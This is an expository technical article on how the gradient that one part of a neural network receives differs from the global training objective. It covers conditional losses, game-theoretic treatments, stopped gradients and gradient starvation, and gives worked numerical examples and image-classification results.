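# How the training signal reaching one part of a neural network differs from the overall training objective

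## What a part of a network receives during training

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The network consists of many simple parts. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. A layer is a group of neurons that operate in parallel. In transformers, the networks behind modern language models, an attention head moves information from one position in a text to another. A component is any part with its own parameters, and a subcircuit, or circuit, is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

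Training usually adjusts all of a network's parameters to lower one number, the global loss. Standard training computes a single gradient of this loss for the whole network. Each component changes only in response to its own part of that gradient, and that part depends on what the rest of the network already does. No component follows the gradient of some other function, so a layer or a head does not literally have its own objective. The phrase "a different objective" can still be useful, but it needs a precise meaning, and there are at least four to choose from.

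### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

The global loss is an average over the training data. If ℓᵢ measures how far the network's output on example i lies from the desired output, and there are N examples, then

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ.

The gradient of L is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes when only that parameter changes slightly. At each step, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each derivative from its parameter. As Ren (2025) explains in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, N is usually so large that practitioners estimate the gradient from a few examples, or even one. The estimate is noisy, so a single step may raise the total loss, but the noise tends to average out over many steps.

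Backpropagation is the standard method for computing the gradient. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) derives it first for a network with one hidden layer between input and output. When the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to the output is the prediction minus the label. The derivative for a weight inside a hidden neuron is this error multiplied by the weight connecting the neuron to the output, the slope of the neuron's activation function, and the input to the weight being updated. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 too high, the connecting weight is 3, the slope is 0.5 and the input is 2. The derivative is then 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6, so gradient descent lowers the weight. If the connecting weight were −3, the derivative would be −0.6, and gradient descent would raise the weight for the same example and output error.

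In deeper networks, the calculation runs backward one layer at a time. Each neuron receives the errors of all the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. This division of responsibility for the loss is called credit assignment, which *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014) describes as assigning blame to a neuron through all its downstream connections. The paper's experiments replaced the connecting weights in the backward pass with fixed random numbers, and the hidden layers still learned, although the signal they received was not the true gradient. Every component therefore receives part of a single gradient under exact backpropagation, but not under every training method.

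### One component's share

Let w stand for the parameters of one component and hᵢ for its output on example i. The chain rule of calculus gives

∂L/∂w = (1/N) Σᵢ (∂hᵢ/∂w)ᵀ δᵢ, where δᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ.

The first factor in the sum describes how the component's output depends on its own parameters. The second, δᵢ, is the error signal, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the component's output on that example. Wang and Ji include the activation function's slope in the error signal, while here it is part of the first factor, but the product is the same. Later parts of the network affect the error signal directly through their weights. Every other part affects it indirectly by helping to determine how wrong the final output is.

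*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) writes the gradient of a weight matrix in a language model as a sum over tokens, the words or pieces of words into which the model divides a text. Each term multiplies the input vector that the matrix received by the error signal at its output. A prompt of n tokens therefore yields a gradient matrix of rank at most n, so the update from that prompt is a combination of at most n input vectors, however large the matrix is.

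Classifiers and language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The network first produces a score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The error signal at each score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. If the network gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three answers and the first is correct, the error signal is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the other two. Once the correct answer has a probability of 0.99, its entry is only −0.01. Ren treats the error signal as the force that an example exerts on the network, which weakens as the network learns to classify the example well.

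*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's residual stream as a running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which every later layer reads. Addition passes derivatives back unchanged, so the error signal at the top of the stream reaches every earlier layer directly, along with further terms that come back through the layers in between. Katz and colleagues point out that this top-level signal is therefore part of the gradients of all the feed-forward layers (the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention), if one ignores normalization and dropout. Elhage and colleagues also show that the heads of one attention layer work independently and add their results to the stream. All the heads in a layer therefore receive the same error signal at a given token, and their gradients differ only because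 their outputs depend differently on their parameters.

Circuits are harder to delimit than heads. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) look for circuits as directions in parameter space, meaning combined changes to many parameters that strongly affect the loss on some examples but hardly affect it on others. They find these directions by decomposing the gradients of individual examples into a few recurring parts. In a toy network that compresses five input features into two hidden dimensions, the method recovered one direction for each feature, and moving the parameters along a direction mainly changed the output for its feature. The decomposition left 19% of the gradient unexplained, which they relate to interference between features that are active together. They also think circuits in real models are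 very unlikely to use separate parameters. If they are right, a circuit's share of the gradient is often the component along a direction in parameter space rather than the gradient on a separate set of parameters.

### Conditional loss, and an example with two numbers

A component's conditional loss is the global loss as a function of that component's parameters alone, with all other parameters held at their current values. Its gradient at the current parameters equals the component's part of the global gradient, so a small enough step down the conditional loss also lowers the global loss if the other parameters stay fixed. But the shape of the conditional loss, including where its minimum lies, depends on the current values of the other parameters.

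A network with two parameters shows how the training signal to one parameter depends on the other. Let the output be a + b, let the target be 1, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(a + b − 1)². If a is held at 0.9, the conditional loss of b is ½(b − 0.1)², and training moves b towards 0.1, so b adds a little to a's contribution. If a is held at 1.5, the conditional loss becomes ½(b + 0.5)², and training moves b towards −0.5, so b cancels part of a's contribution. In this second case, moving b from 0 to −0.5 reduces the same overall loss from 0.125 to zero, although someone who looked at b alone might conclude that it worked against the network's task.

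Ordinary training changes a and b together. The derivative of the loss is a + b − 1 with respect to each parameter, so they always move by equal amounts. Starting from a = 0.9 and b = 0, small steps bring them to 0.95 and 0.05. Starting from a = 1.5 and b = 0, they reach 1.25 and −0.25. In both cases b moves only halfway to the value that minimized its initial conditional loss, because the change in a removes the other half of the error. Large steps can overshoot. If each parameter jumps at once to the value that would be best with the other held fixed, the pair (0.9, 0) becomes (1, 0.1), and the output goes from 0.1 too low to 0.1 too high.

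A single conditional loss is therefore a poor guide to what a component will learn. A component's effective objective is what training as a whole pushes it to do, through both its changing conditional loss and any signal that only it receives. The term describes pressures on parameters and implies nothing about whether the component represents a goal.

### Four senses of "a different objective"

The mildest sense is that components weight the training examples differently. Many networks use neurons whose output is exactly zero, with zero slope, whenever their weighted input is negative. On examples where such a neuron is off, the first factor in the gradient formula is zero, so the example contributes nothing to the neuron's update. A neuron that is on for 3% of the examples learns only from those, and for small changes its conditional loss is the loss on those examples plus a constant. The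 weights can also shift over time, because the error signal fades on examples the network has learned. Ren trained a four-layer network on artificial data with three classes and followed its predictions on points of varying difficulty. For a point whose label disagreed with its surroundings, the prediction moved first towards the class of similar points nearby and only later towards the given label. Ren attributes this to the neighbors' influence, which dominates at first but decays once the network fits them. This reweighting over time affects the whole network, whereas the on-and-off pattern is specific to each neuron. The same fading causes gradient starvation, in which, according to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one quickly learned feature removes the error from which the network would have learned another.

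A component's target can also depend on the other components, as b's does in the example. Elhage and colleagues describe a case in language models. A transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, so it can do no better than reproduce the statistics of token pairs. Larger transformers still have this direct route from input to output, but their other parts predict much of what the pair statistics would. The direct route appears to keep what is left over, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which no general rule of grammar supplies. Its parameters have the same form in both networks and the loss is the same, but they learn different things. Elhage and colleagues also report hints of the a = 1.5 case, in heads and neurons that seem to write the negative of what earlier layers wrote.

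*The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Fahlman and Lebiere, 1990) describes the moving target problem. A hidden unit (the paper's term for a neuron) receives only its inputs and its error signal. The error signal "defines the problem that the unit is trying to solve", but that problem changes constantly because all the other units are learning too. One example is what the paper calls the herd effect. Suppose a network must solve two subtasks, A and B, and A produces the larger error. More units than necessary learn to solve A. B is then the only error left, so they all begin to learn B instead, and A becomes unsolved again. The units usually divide between the two subtasks eventually, but this can take a long time.

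To fix this, they trained one new hidden unit at a time and then froze its incoming weights. On a standard test at the time, in which a network must separate 194 points on two interlocking spirals, the method succeeded in all 100 runs and needed 1,700 passes through the data on average. The best earlier result they cite for standard backpropagation was 20,000 passes. The improvement fits their diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because the new method also changed the network's wiring, selected the best of eight candidate units each time, and trained those candidates on a different score.

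That score is an example of the strongest sense, a signal that only one component receives. In Fahlman and Lebiere's method, training adjusts a candidate unit's incoming weights to maximize the size of the covariance between the unit's output and the existing network's remaining errors, summed over the network's outputs. The sign of the covariance is irrelevant because training later sets the weights from the new unit to the outputs, which can be positive or negative. The candidate unit therefore has its own objective, distinct from the global loss. In the other three senses, training adjusts the component to reduce the global loss, and the difference is in which examples count for the component, where its best setting lies, or how long that setting stays the same.

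### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical results can show what must happen under stated assumptions, for instance that learning one feature slows the learning of another, but not that a large network meets those assumptions. Controlled experiments on small models come closer to identifying causes, because the experimenter knows which circuits could solve the task and can remove or freeze one to see how the others develop. Finding out whether the same competition between circuits matters in a model with billions of parameters requires measurements of ordinary training runs. Such measurements can establish that layers and heads learn at different times or come to oppose one another, but these patterns usually have several possible explanations, and the division of the gradient is only one of them.

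Experiments that alter the gradient can test that explanation directly. If blocking or rescaling the signal to one part changes what the part learns, the signal was a cause. These experiments provide less evidence about how often unaltered training produces the same effect. Arguments about learned goals are the least settled, because they extend findings about heads and features to aims that a whole system might pursue. These arguments can identify what other conditions would have to hold for a network to acquire a proxy goal, a learned aim that matched the training objective on the training data but was not the same as it. Experiments are needed to test whether those conditions hold.

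## Whether the parts share one objective, in theory

Game theory studies situations where each participant's result depends on everyone's choices, and several researchers have used it to describe how neural networks train. The players are the network's components, a component's move is a setting of its parameters, and its payoff is a loss, where lower is better. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves from which no player can lower its loss by changing only its own move. In these terms, the conditional loss is a player's loss when the other players' moves stay fixed.

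### Components as players

*Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (Balduzzi, 2015) treats each layer as a player and gives every layer the loss of the whole network. If each layer then follows the gradient of that loss, the result is ordinary backpropagation. Treating single neurons or groups of layers as the players would produce the same training run. Under exact backpropagation all the players have the same payoff, so calling components players doesn't imply that they have separate objectives.

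One player's view of that payoff can still be quite particular. Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, works it out for linear networks, whose neurons have no activation function. Let h be a neuron's output and s the sensitivity of the network's output to h, which is the sum of the weights of all paths from the neuron to the output (a path's weight is the product of the weights along it). Let r be the part of the network's output that comes from paths avoiding the neuron. If the target is y and the loss is the squared error, the neuron's conditional loss on one example is

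(s·h + r − y)² = s²·(h − (y − r)/s)².

The neuron thus fits a linear regression to what the other paths leave unexplained. If y = 10, r = 4 and s = 2, its target is 3, and its squared error is multiplied by four. If s = 0, its weights have no effect on the loss. The conditional loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, in the neuron's own weights, but the loss is not convex in all the weights together.

Balduzzi extends this to rectifiers, neurons that are on for some examples and off for others. On any one example, the active rectifiers form a linear network. He proves that a rectifier network converges to a critical point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. The speed of convergence depends on the neurons' regret. A neuron's regret is its loss on the examples where it was active, minus the loss that the best fixed weights would have given on those examples. The theorem doesn't guarantee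 that the critical point is a minimum.

In *Deep Learning Games*, Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016) describe a game in which a separate player controls each neuron's incoming weights, and all these players have the same payoff. Additional players replace the loss and the activation functions with straight-line approximations at the current point. They prove that when the weights are unconstrained, the game's Nash equilibria correspond one to one with the network's critical points. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover rectifiers, though smooth functions can approximate them closely.

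The correspondence includes points that are not minima because the approximations are straight lines. Where the gradient is zero, each approximation is flat in any one neuron's weights, so no player gains by moving alone. This holds even at a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Schuurmans and Zinkevich note that several players moving together could sometimes still do better.

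### An equilibrium that is not a minimum

The same thing can happen without any approximation. Consider a chain of two weights with input 1 and target 1, so that the output is w₁w₂ and the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and it is 0.5 at w₁ = w₂ = 0. From that point, changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero, so the loss stays at 0.5. The derivatives there, (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ for w₁ and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ for w₂, are also both zero. The point is therefore an equilibrium, even though moving both weights to 0.1 would lower the loss to 0.49 and moving both to 1 would lower it to zero.

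Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, give an even simpler case, in which two players share the loss xy. The origin is both a Nash equilibrium and a saddle point. They conclude that training methods should look for stable fixed points, which for a single loss are minima, rather than Nash equilibria.

Gradient descent rarely ends at a saddle like this one. In the two-weight chain, small steps lead to the origin only from starting points on the line w₁ = −w₂. But the saddle still slows training, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. From w₁ = w₂ = 0.01, with a step size of 0.1, both weights grow by about 10% per step and take roughly 40 steps to reach 0.5.

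Large steps cause a different problem, because a step that lowers the loss when one weight moves can raise it when both move. At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the loss is 0.28 and each derivative is −0.375. With a step size of 4, gradient descent raises a weight by 1.5, to 2. If only one weight moves, the product becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the loss falls to zero. If both move, the product becomes 4 and the loss rises to 4.5. Each weight has moved to the minimum of its conditional loss, but that minimum is at 2 only when the other weight is at 0.5. A step size of 4/3 would have taken both weights to 1 and the loss to zero. With a step size above about 2.2, the joint step raises the loss.

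Schuurmans and Zinkevich remark that players with a common goal can still take actions that "interfere with one another". In this example, the players interfere only because they move at the same time. The interference disappears when the steps are small enough, whereas a real difference between objectives would remain.

### A test for a single objective

Suppose training subtracts a small multiple of g_a from parameter a and of g_b from parameter b, where both quantities can depend on both parameters. If they are the derivatives of a single function F, then

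∂g_a/∂b = ∂g_b/∂a,

because both sides equal the second derivative of F with respect to a and b, and for smooth functions the order of differentiation doesn't matter. With more parameters, the matrix of all such cross-derivatives must be symmetric. The converse also holds if the update rule is smooth and defined for all parameter values: symmetry then guarantees that some F exists. Letcher and colleagues define potential games by this test. In such games, simultaneous gradient descent by all the players is gradient descent on one function. Exact backpropagation passes automatically, with the global loss as F.

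Now let component a also descend a term c·a·b that is hidden from b. The updates become

g_a = ∂L/∂a + c·b and g_b = ∂L/∂b.

The cross-derivatives differ by c, so unless c is zero, no single function has these updates as its gradient. This can be checked by moving around a unit square from (0, 0), where a rises to 1, b rises to 1, a falls to 0 and b falls to 0. The extra signal c·b contributes nothing while a rises, because b = 0, but contributes −c while a falls, because b = 1. A function with this gradient would have to change by −c even though a and b return to their starting values.

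The hidden term can also push the network away from a minimum of the shared loss. In the earlier example, L = ½(a + b − 1)², suppose a = b = 0.5 and c = 0.2. The loss is zero, so b receives no gradient, but a receives a gradient of 0.1 from the hidden term c·a·b. Gradient descent therefore lowers a, which raises L however small the step. If b descended the hidden term as well, training would follow the gradient of a single function, L + c·a·b.

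Two players with fully opposed losses may make no progress. Letcher and colleagues consider players whose losses are xy and −xy, where the first controls x and the second controls y. If both descend their own gradients in infinitesimal steps, the point (x, y) circles the origin forever. Gradient descent on a single function cannot do this, because the function would have to fall all the way around the circle and still return to its starting value.

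A private term breaks the symmetry only if it involves another component's parameters. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, doesn't break it, because each layer's penalty depends only on that layer's weights and so has zero cross-derivatives with other layers. Training still descends a single function, the sum of L and every layer's penalty.

Failing the test doesn't always mean that the objectives conflict. Suppose a and b follow the same loss with learning rates η_a and η_b. The cross-derivatives are then η_a·∂²L/∂a∂b and η_b·∂²L/∂a∂b, which differ whenever the rates differ and the second derivative is not zero. For small steps, though, the loss changes at the rate

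−η_a(∂L/∂a)² − η_b(∂L/∂b)²,

which is never positive. An older and broader definition of potential games, which Letcher and colleagues also give, covers this case by allowing each player a positive scaling factor. Dividing each update by its learning rate restores the symmetry.

Unequal learning rates can still affect what each component learns. In the example with L = ½(a + b − 1)², suppose a and b both start at zero and training takes small steps. If a learns three times as fast as b, they reach a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, whereas with equal rates they reach 0.5 each. The loss is zero in both cases.

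### Where real training departs from one shared gradient

A stopped gradient treats a quantity as a constant in the backward pass, even though it depends on parameters, and this can give components different objectives. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, describes an example in a large language model. A small module, the indexer, scores earlier tokens so that the attention mechanism reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The indexer trains on its own loss, which measures how far its scores differ from the main model's pattern of attention. The rest of the model trains only on predicting the next token. The indexer's choices affect those predictions, and the main model's attention sets the indexer's target, but neither part receives the derivative of the other's loss. This arrangement generally fails the symmetry test in the same way as the hidden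 term c·a·b.

During a 1,000-step warm-up, DeepSeek's researchers froze the main model and trained only the indexer, so training in that stage followed one function, the indexer's own loss. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and trains a similar module without ever loading the roughly trillion-parameter main model into GPU memory. Passing the symmetry test therefore shows that training follows one objective, but that objective need not be the global loss.

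In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards. One method, temporal difference learning, trains an estimate of future reward to match the reward just received plus the system's own estimate for the next situation. In practice the target often comes from an older copy of the estimator, and Balduzzi pointed out in a 2015 essay that this turns the method into gradient descent. The copy stays constant between refreshes, so the objective is fixed until the next refresh changes it. Researchers also deliberately block gradients to control which part of a network learns something.

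An auxiliary loss, an extra term added to the main loss, always changes the objective, but it gives components different objectives only if some component that affects the term doesn't receive its gradient. In networks with built-in modules, every component that affects the load-balancing loss usually receives its gradient, so all components descend the same sum. Letcher and colleagues list several systems that train on more than one interacting loss, including generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones, and agents that receive an additional reward for curiosity.

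Per-parameter rescaling mainly changes how fast each parameter moves. Adam, a standard training method, keeps running averages of each parameter's derivative and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *Dynamic Game Theoretic Neural Optimizer* (Liu, Chen and Theodorou, 2021) shows that, for layers with a common objective, plain gradient descent and RMSprop, a forerunner of Adam, start from the same gradient and differ only in how they rescale it. Positive rescaling doesn't reverse any parameter's direction, so a small enough step still lowers the loss used to compute the gradient. Like unequal learning rates, it usually fails the symmetry test and can change which solution training reaches. Adam's running average of past derivatives can also briefly move a parameter in a direction that raises the loss.

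Gradient clipping caps the size of an update. Scaling the whole gradient by one factor makes the step smaller without changing its direction. Clipping each component separately acts like giving the parameters unequal learning rates.

When the gradient comes from small batches of examples, both clipping and rescaling can reverse the direction in which training moves a parameter. Suppose a parameter's derivative is 4 on one batch and −1 on each of three others. The average is 0.25, so descent on the full loss would lower the parameter. Clipping each derivative to a size of at most 1 gives 1, −1, −1 and −1, whose average is −0.5, so training raises the parameter instead. Dividing each derivative by its own size has the same effect. Adam reduces this problem because its long average of squared derivatives keeps the divisor similar from batch to batch. Clipping changes the objective by giving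 less weight to rare examples with large gradients, though all the components still receive signals from the same loss.

### Designs that give neurons their own utility

Some researchers have deliberately given neurons different payoffs. In *Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention for Error-Backpropagation-Like Training*, Soltani Moakhar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2023) define the payoff of a neuron before the last layer as the length of its vector of outgoing weights, which increases when neurons in the next layer rely on it more. Only the last layer has the network's loss as its payoff. Under several assumptions, including very small updates, they derive each neuron's best response and call the resulting algorithm BackMAN.

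BackMAN sends signals backward much as backpropagation does, but each neuron multiplies its signal by a scaling factor before passing it on. If all the factors equal 1 and the activation functions are piecewise linear, the algorithm is exactly gradient descent. Otherwise the factors can change the direction of an update as well as its size. Suppose a neuron feeds two others through weights of 1, and they send back signals of 3 and −2, which sum to 1. If the factors are 0.5 for the 3 and 1 for the −2, the sum becomes −0.5, and the earlier neuron's update reverses. Adam rescales each derivative only after backpropagation has finished, so it doesn't alter the signals that reach earlier layers.

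Despite the different utilities, BackMAN came close to backpropagation on some image classification tests. It reached 98.93% accuracy against backpropagation's 99.10% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 91.33% against 92.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, at 63.00% against 75.61%. Local payoffs can therefore lead to good performance on a global task, at least when designers choose payoffs whose signals resemble the gradient.

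*Giving Up Control: Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ott, 2020) departs further from backpropagation. Each neuron is a separate reinforcement learner that either fires or stays silent. It can receive the reward for the whole task along with local rewards, such as for predicting which neurons will fire next or keeping the layer's activity at a certain level. Ott tested these networks on balancing a pole on a moving cart. With all the rewards, networks of one, two and five layers reached the target score after an average of 1,480, 1,910 and 4,824 attempts. With only the task reward, one-layer networks needed an average of 7,691 attempts, and every deeper network used all 20,000 attempts allowed.

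In the task-only condition, every neuron had the same payoff, as in backpropagation, yet the deeper networks failed. A likely reason is that the reward was a single number for the whole network and contained no information about how any one neuron's firing had affected it. Backpropagation's error signal supplies that information. A common objective is therefore not enough for learning, which also depends on credit assignment. The experiment was preliminary, with one simple task and ten runs per condition.

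### How large the effects are

The updates fail the symmetry test however small the hidden term is. If c is one millionth, no single function describes the updates exactly, but L may describe them well enough for every practical purpose. Similarly, the two-weight chain proves that an equilibrium can be a bad saddle point, but it doesn't show how much time a large network spends near one.

Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, try to connect the theory to measurable inefficiency in language models. They assign each attention head a fixed share of the cross-entropy loss as its payoff, plus weight decay on its own parameters. They prove that this is a potential game with scaling factors, so the heads' payoffs don't conflict. They measure inefficiency against a different, "social" objective, which adds penalties for redundancy between heads and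 for the amount of information each head carries about the input. Training that ignores these penalties may do poorly on the social objective even if it minimizes the cross-entropy loss perfectly.

They then fine-tuned a small model with extra loss terms that discourage redundancy. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, scores on six tests of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) improved by about 8% on average, while average scores on knowledge tests hardly changed. This is evidence that the added terms help, but it doesn't show that heads had been working against the original loss, since penalizing redundancy could improve these scores for other reasons.

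*DeepSeek-V3.2* provides rough evidence at much larger scale. It reports no substantial loss of performance compared with the previous model, which had no separately trained indexer, so a model can evidently still be strong when the objective is divided in this way. But the comparison also changed how many tokens the attention mechanism reads, and it included no version whose indexer learned from the language-modeling loss, so it cannot isolate the effect of the stopped gradient.

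In principle, researchers can measure the asymmetry directly. A network with a billion parameters has a billion times a billion cross-derivatives, too many to list, but Letcher and colleagues' method computes the matrix's effect along a chosen direction with about as much computation as two extra backpropagation passes. Sampling directions could indicate how far an update rule is from following one function at a given moment. Finding out whether that difference changes which features or circuits the network eventually learns would still require training runs with and without it.

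## Theory of gradient starvation and its tests in image classifiers

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cats or dogs using a single output score, called a logit, and two features, the photograph's brightness and the animal's shape, add to that score. Training uses the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The margin m is the logit, with its sign set so that m is positive when the logit favors the correct class. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^−m), and the size of the error signal at the logit is 1/(1 + e^m), which equals the probability the network gives the wrong class.

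While both features contribute 0, the error is 0.5. Once brightness contributes 4, the error on that photograph is about 0.018, so the shape feature learns from it some 28 times more slowly. There is also little left to gain. With brightness at 0, a perfect shape feature could lower the loss by 0.69, but with brightness at 4 it can lower it by only 0.018. If one component computed the shape feature and nothing else, its conditional loss would now be almost flat. This is gradient starvation in its simplest form. (Reinforcement learning researchers also use the term for a separate problem.)

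Starvation affects how much the network relies on each feature when training ends. Suppose brightness has size 3 and shape has size 1 in every example, and each has its own weight, starting at zero. A weight's gradient is the error times the feature's size, and the feature contributes its weight times its size to the logit. Brightness's contribution therefore grows nine times as fast. When the margin reaches 5, brightness supplies 4.5 of it and shape 0.5. Without brightness, shape would have reached a margin of 2.6 in the same training time. But a photograph whose brightness is uninformative would still produce a large error and could train the network to use shape, so the severity of starvation depends on how often one feature appears without the other.

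### The brightened dogs and darkened cats

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term for the effect of a frequent feature on a rarer one. They studied a network with one hidden layer. Every example of one class contains feature 1, a fraction p of them also contain feature 2, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. They prove that an input containing only feature 2 then receives a probability of at most

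1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^p).

If feature 2 appears in a tenth of the examples and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the bound is 72%, even though feature 2 is perfect evidence for the class. At 99%, the bound is 61%. The bound approaches 100% as the required confidence rises, so the theorem describes slow learning, not permanent failure. Part of the gap comes from rarity alone, because the network would be slow to learn a feature found in a tenth of the examples even without competition. The proof assumes that the two classes activate different neurons from the start.

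In one experiment, researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a standard dataset. A network trained on these pictures classified similarly altered test pictures with 100% accuracy but scored only 43.2% on unaltered ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The network clearly depended on brightness. But the experiment didn't measure the gradients or check whether the hidden layers had learned anything about shape that the output didn't use.

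### Features as directions in a linearized network

Pezeshki and colleagues developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*. It covers very wide networks, in which training hardly changes the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The outputs are then approximately linear in the parameters:

ŷ = Φθ.

Here θ is the change in the parameters since the start of training, and Φ has one row for each example, containing the derivatives of the output on that example. If Y is a diagonal matrix of the labels, each +1 or −1, a singular value decomposition gives

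YΦ = U S Vᵀ.

Each row of Vᵀ is a direction in parameter space, and these directions are what the theory calls features. The matrix S contains the strength sⱼ of each feature, and U records how much of each feature every example contains. The network's response to the features is z = S Vᵀθ. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

where the asterisk marks the value at the end of training. In words, strengthening feature i leaves the trained network less responsive to feature j.

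This definition doesn't exactly match the everyday idea. In the example with sizes 3 and 1, brightness and shape always appear together in the same proportion, so the decomposition would merge them into one feature. The definition also compares only end points, not the gradients along the way. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses starvation to explain why image classifiers favor coarse patterns over fine texture, but notes that the original paper never explicitly shows gradients shrinking during training.

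To find the end point, Pezeshki and colleagues add weight decay with strength λ and replace the parameters with one number αᵢ per example. At the end of training, αᵢ equals the error that remains on example i, which is the quantity that fell from 0.5 to 0.018 above. The final parameters are a sum of the examples' derivative vectors, each multiplied by its label and by αᵢ/λ. An example that the network already classifies confidently therefore contributes little. With learning rate η, the numbers follow the equation

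dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) α U S² Uᵀ].

The matrix U S² Uᵀ measures how much the examples' features overlap. When two examples share features, learning from one also changes the network's margin on the other, which links their remaining errors.

Theorem 2 of the paper treats two classes and two features, where each feature appears mainly in its own group of examples but overlaps slightly with the other group. If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, strengthening feature 1 reduces the final response to feature 2. The proof also assumes weak weight decay and a small overlap. In a numerical check with two data points and a larger overlap, the researchers kept one feature's strength at 2 and raised the other's from 2 to 6, and the response to the weaker feature fell as predicted.

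These equations reach the same end point as ordinary training by a different path. With weight decay, the loss of a linearized network has only one minimum, and training ends there whichever feature the network learns first. Theorem 2 therefore proves that features trade off in the final solution, but not that learning one feature first causes the trade-off.

### How spectral decoupling removes the coupling

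The same paper proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the logits:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^−mᵢ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ŷᵢ².

Moving the parameters along a strong feature changes the logits more, so this penalty restrains strong features more than weak ones. In the equation for α, the strengths cancel and leave

dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ].

Each example's error no longer depends on the other examples' errors, so all examples settle at the same error and margin. With λ = 0.1, the margin is about 1.6 and the error about 0.16. Pezeshki and colleagues explain that a network can reduce the loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned or by learning another one, and the penalty discourages the extra confidence.

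The cancellation requires a network flexible enough to set its output on each training example separately. The examples must also differ in which features they contain. Spectral decoupling would not change the nine-to-one split between brightness and shape, because every example in that case contains both in the same proportion.

In their first test, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When they shifted the groups slightly so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and the Adam optimizer didn't change this, but spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary that used both coordinates.

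### Colored digits and hair color

In Colored MNIST, a network must distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, with each digit colored red or green. Color matches the label in 90% of images in one training set and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grayscale images reached 73.0%, close to the 75% maximum set by deliberate errors in the labels.

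The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned the color rule, since it scored 9.4% on blank colored images, the same as the ordinary network. But it was not completely confident in its answers, as the ordinary network was, and when a digit was present, the digit's shape could outweigh its color.

These results provide little evidence about whether starvation caused the original failure. In the training images, color matches the label more often than shape does, so even an ideal classifier would follow color whenever the two disagreed. Ordinary training should therefore do badly on the test images with or without starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues also caution that the benchmark lets researchers tune each method on the test environment, which real applications don't allow. They present the result only as evidence that spectral decoupling can give some control over which features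 a network learns.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond from dark hair. This is a better test because hair color is visible in the picture and, apart from labeling mistakes, determines the label. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, so a network can do well on average by associating blond hair with women. With ordinary training, accuracy on blond men, the worst-performing group, was 40.35%. Spectral decoupling raised it to 83.24% but lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%.

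In the CelebA experiment, the penalty pulled the logits towards a chosen value instead of zero, with a separate value and strength for each hair color. The researchers tuned these four settings to maximize worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing each image's group. They used separate settings because one hair color was 5.65 times as common as the other, so some of the gain may come from correcting that imbalance.

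Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, repeated the comparison and also tuned the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training. Accuracy on the worst CelebA group was as follows:

| Experiment | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Starvation* | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| Puli and colleagues, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 81.4% |
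| Puli and colleagues, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 70.3% |

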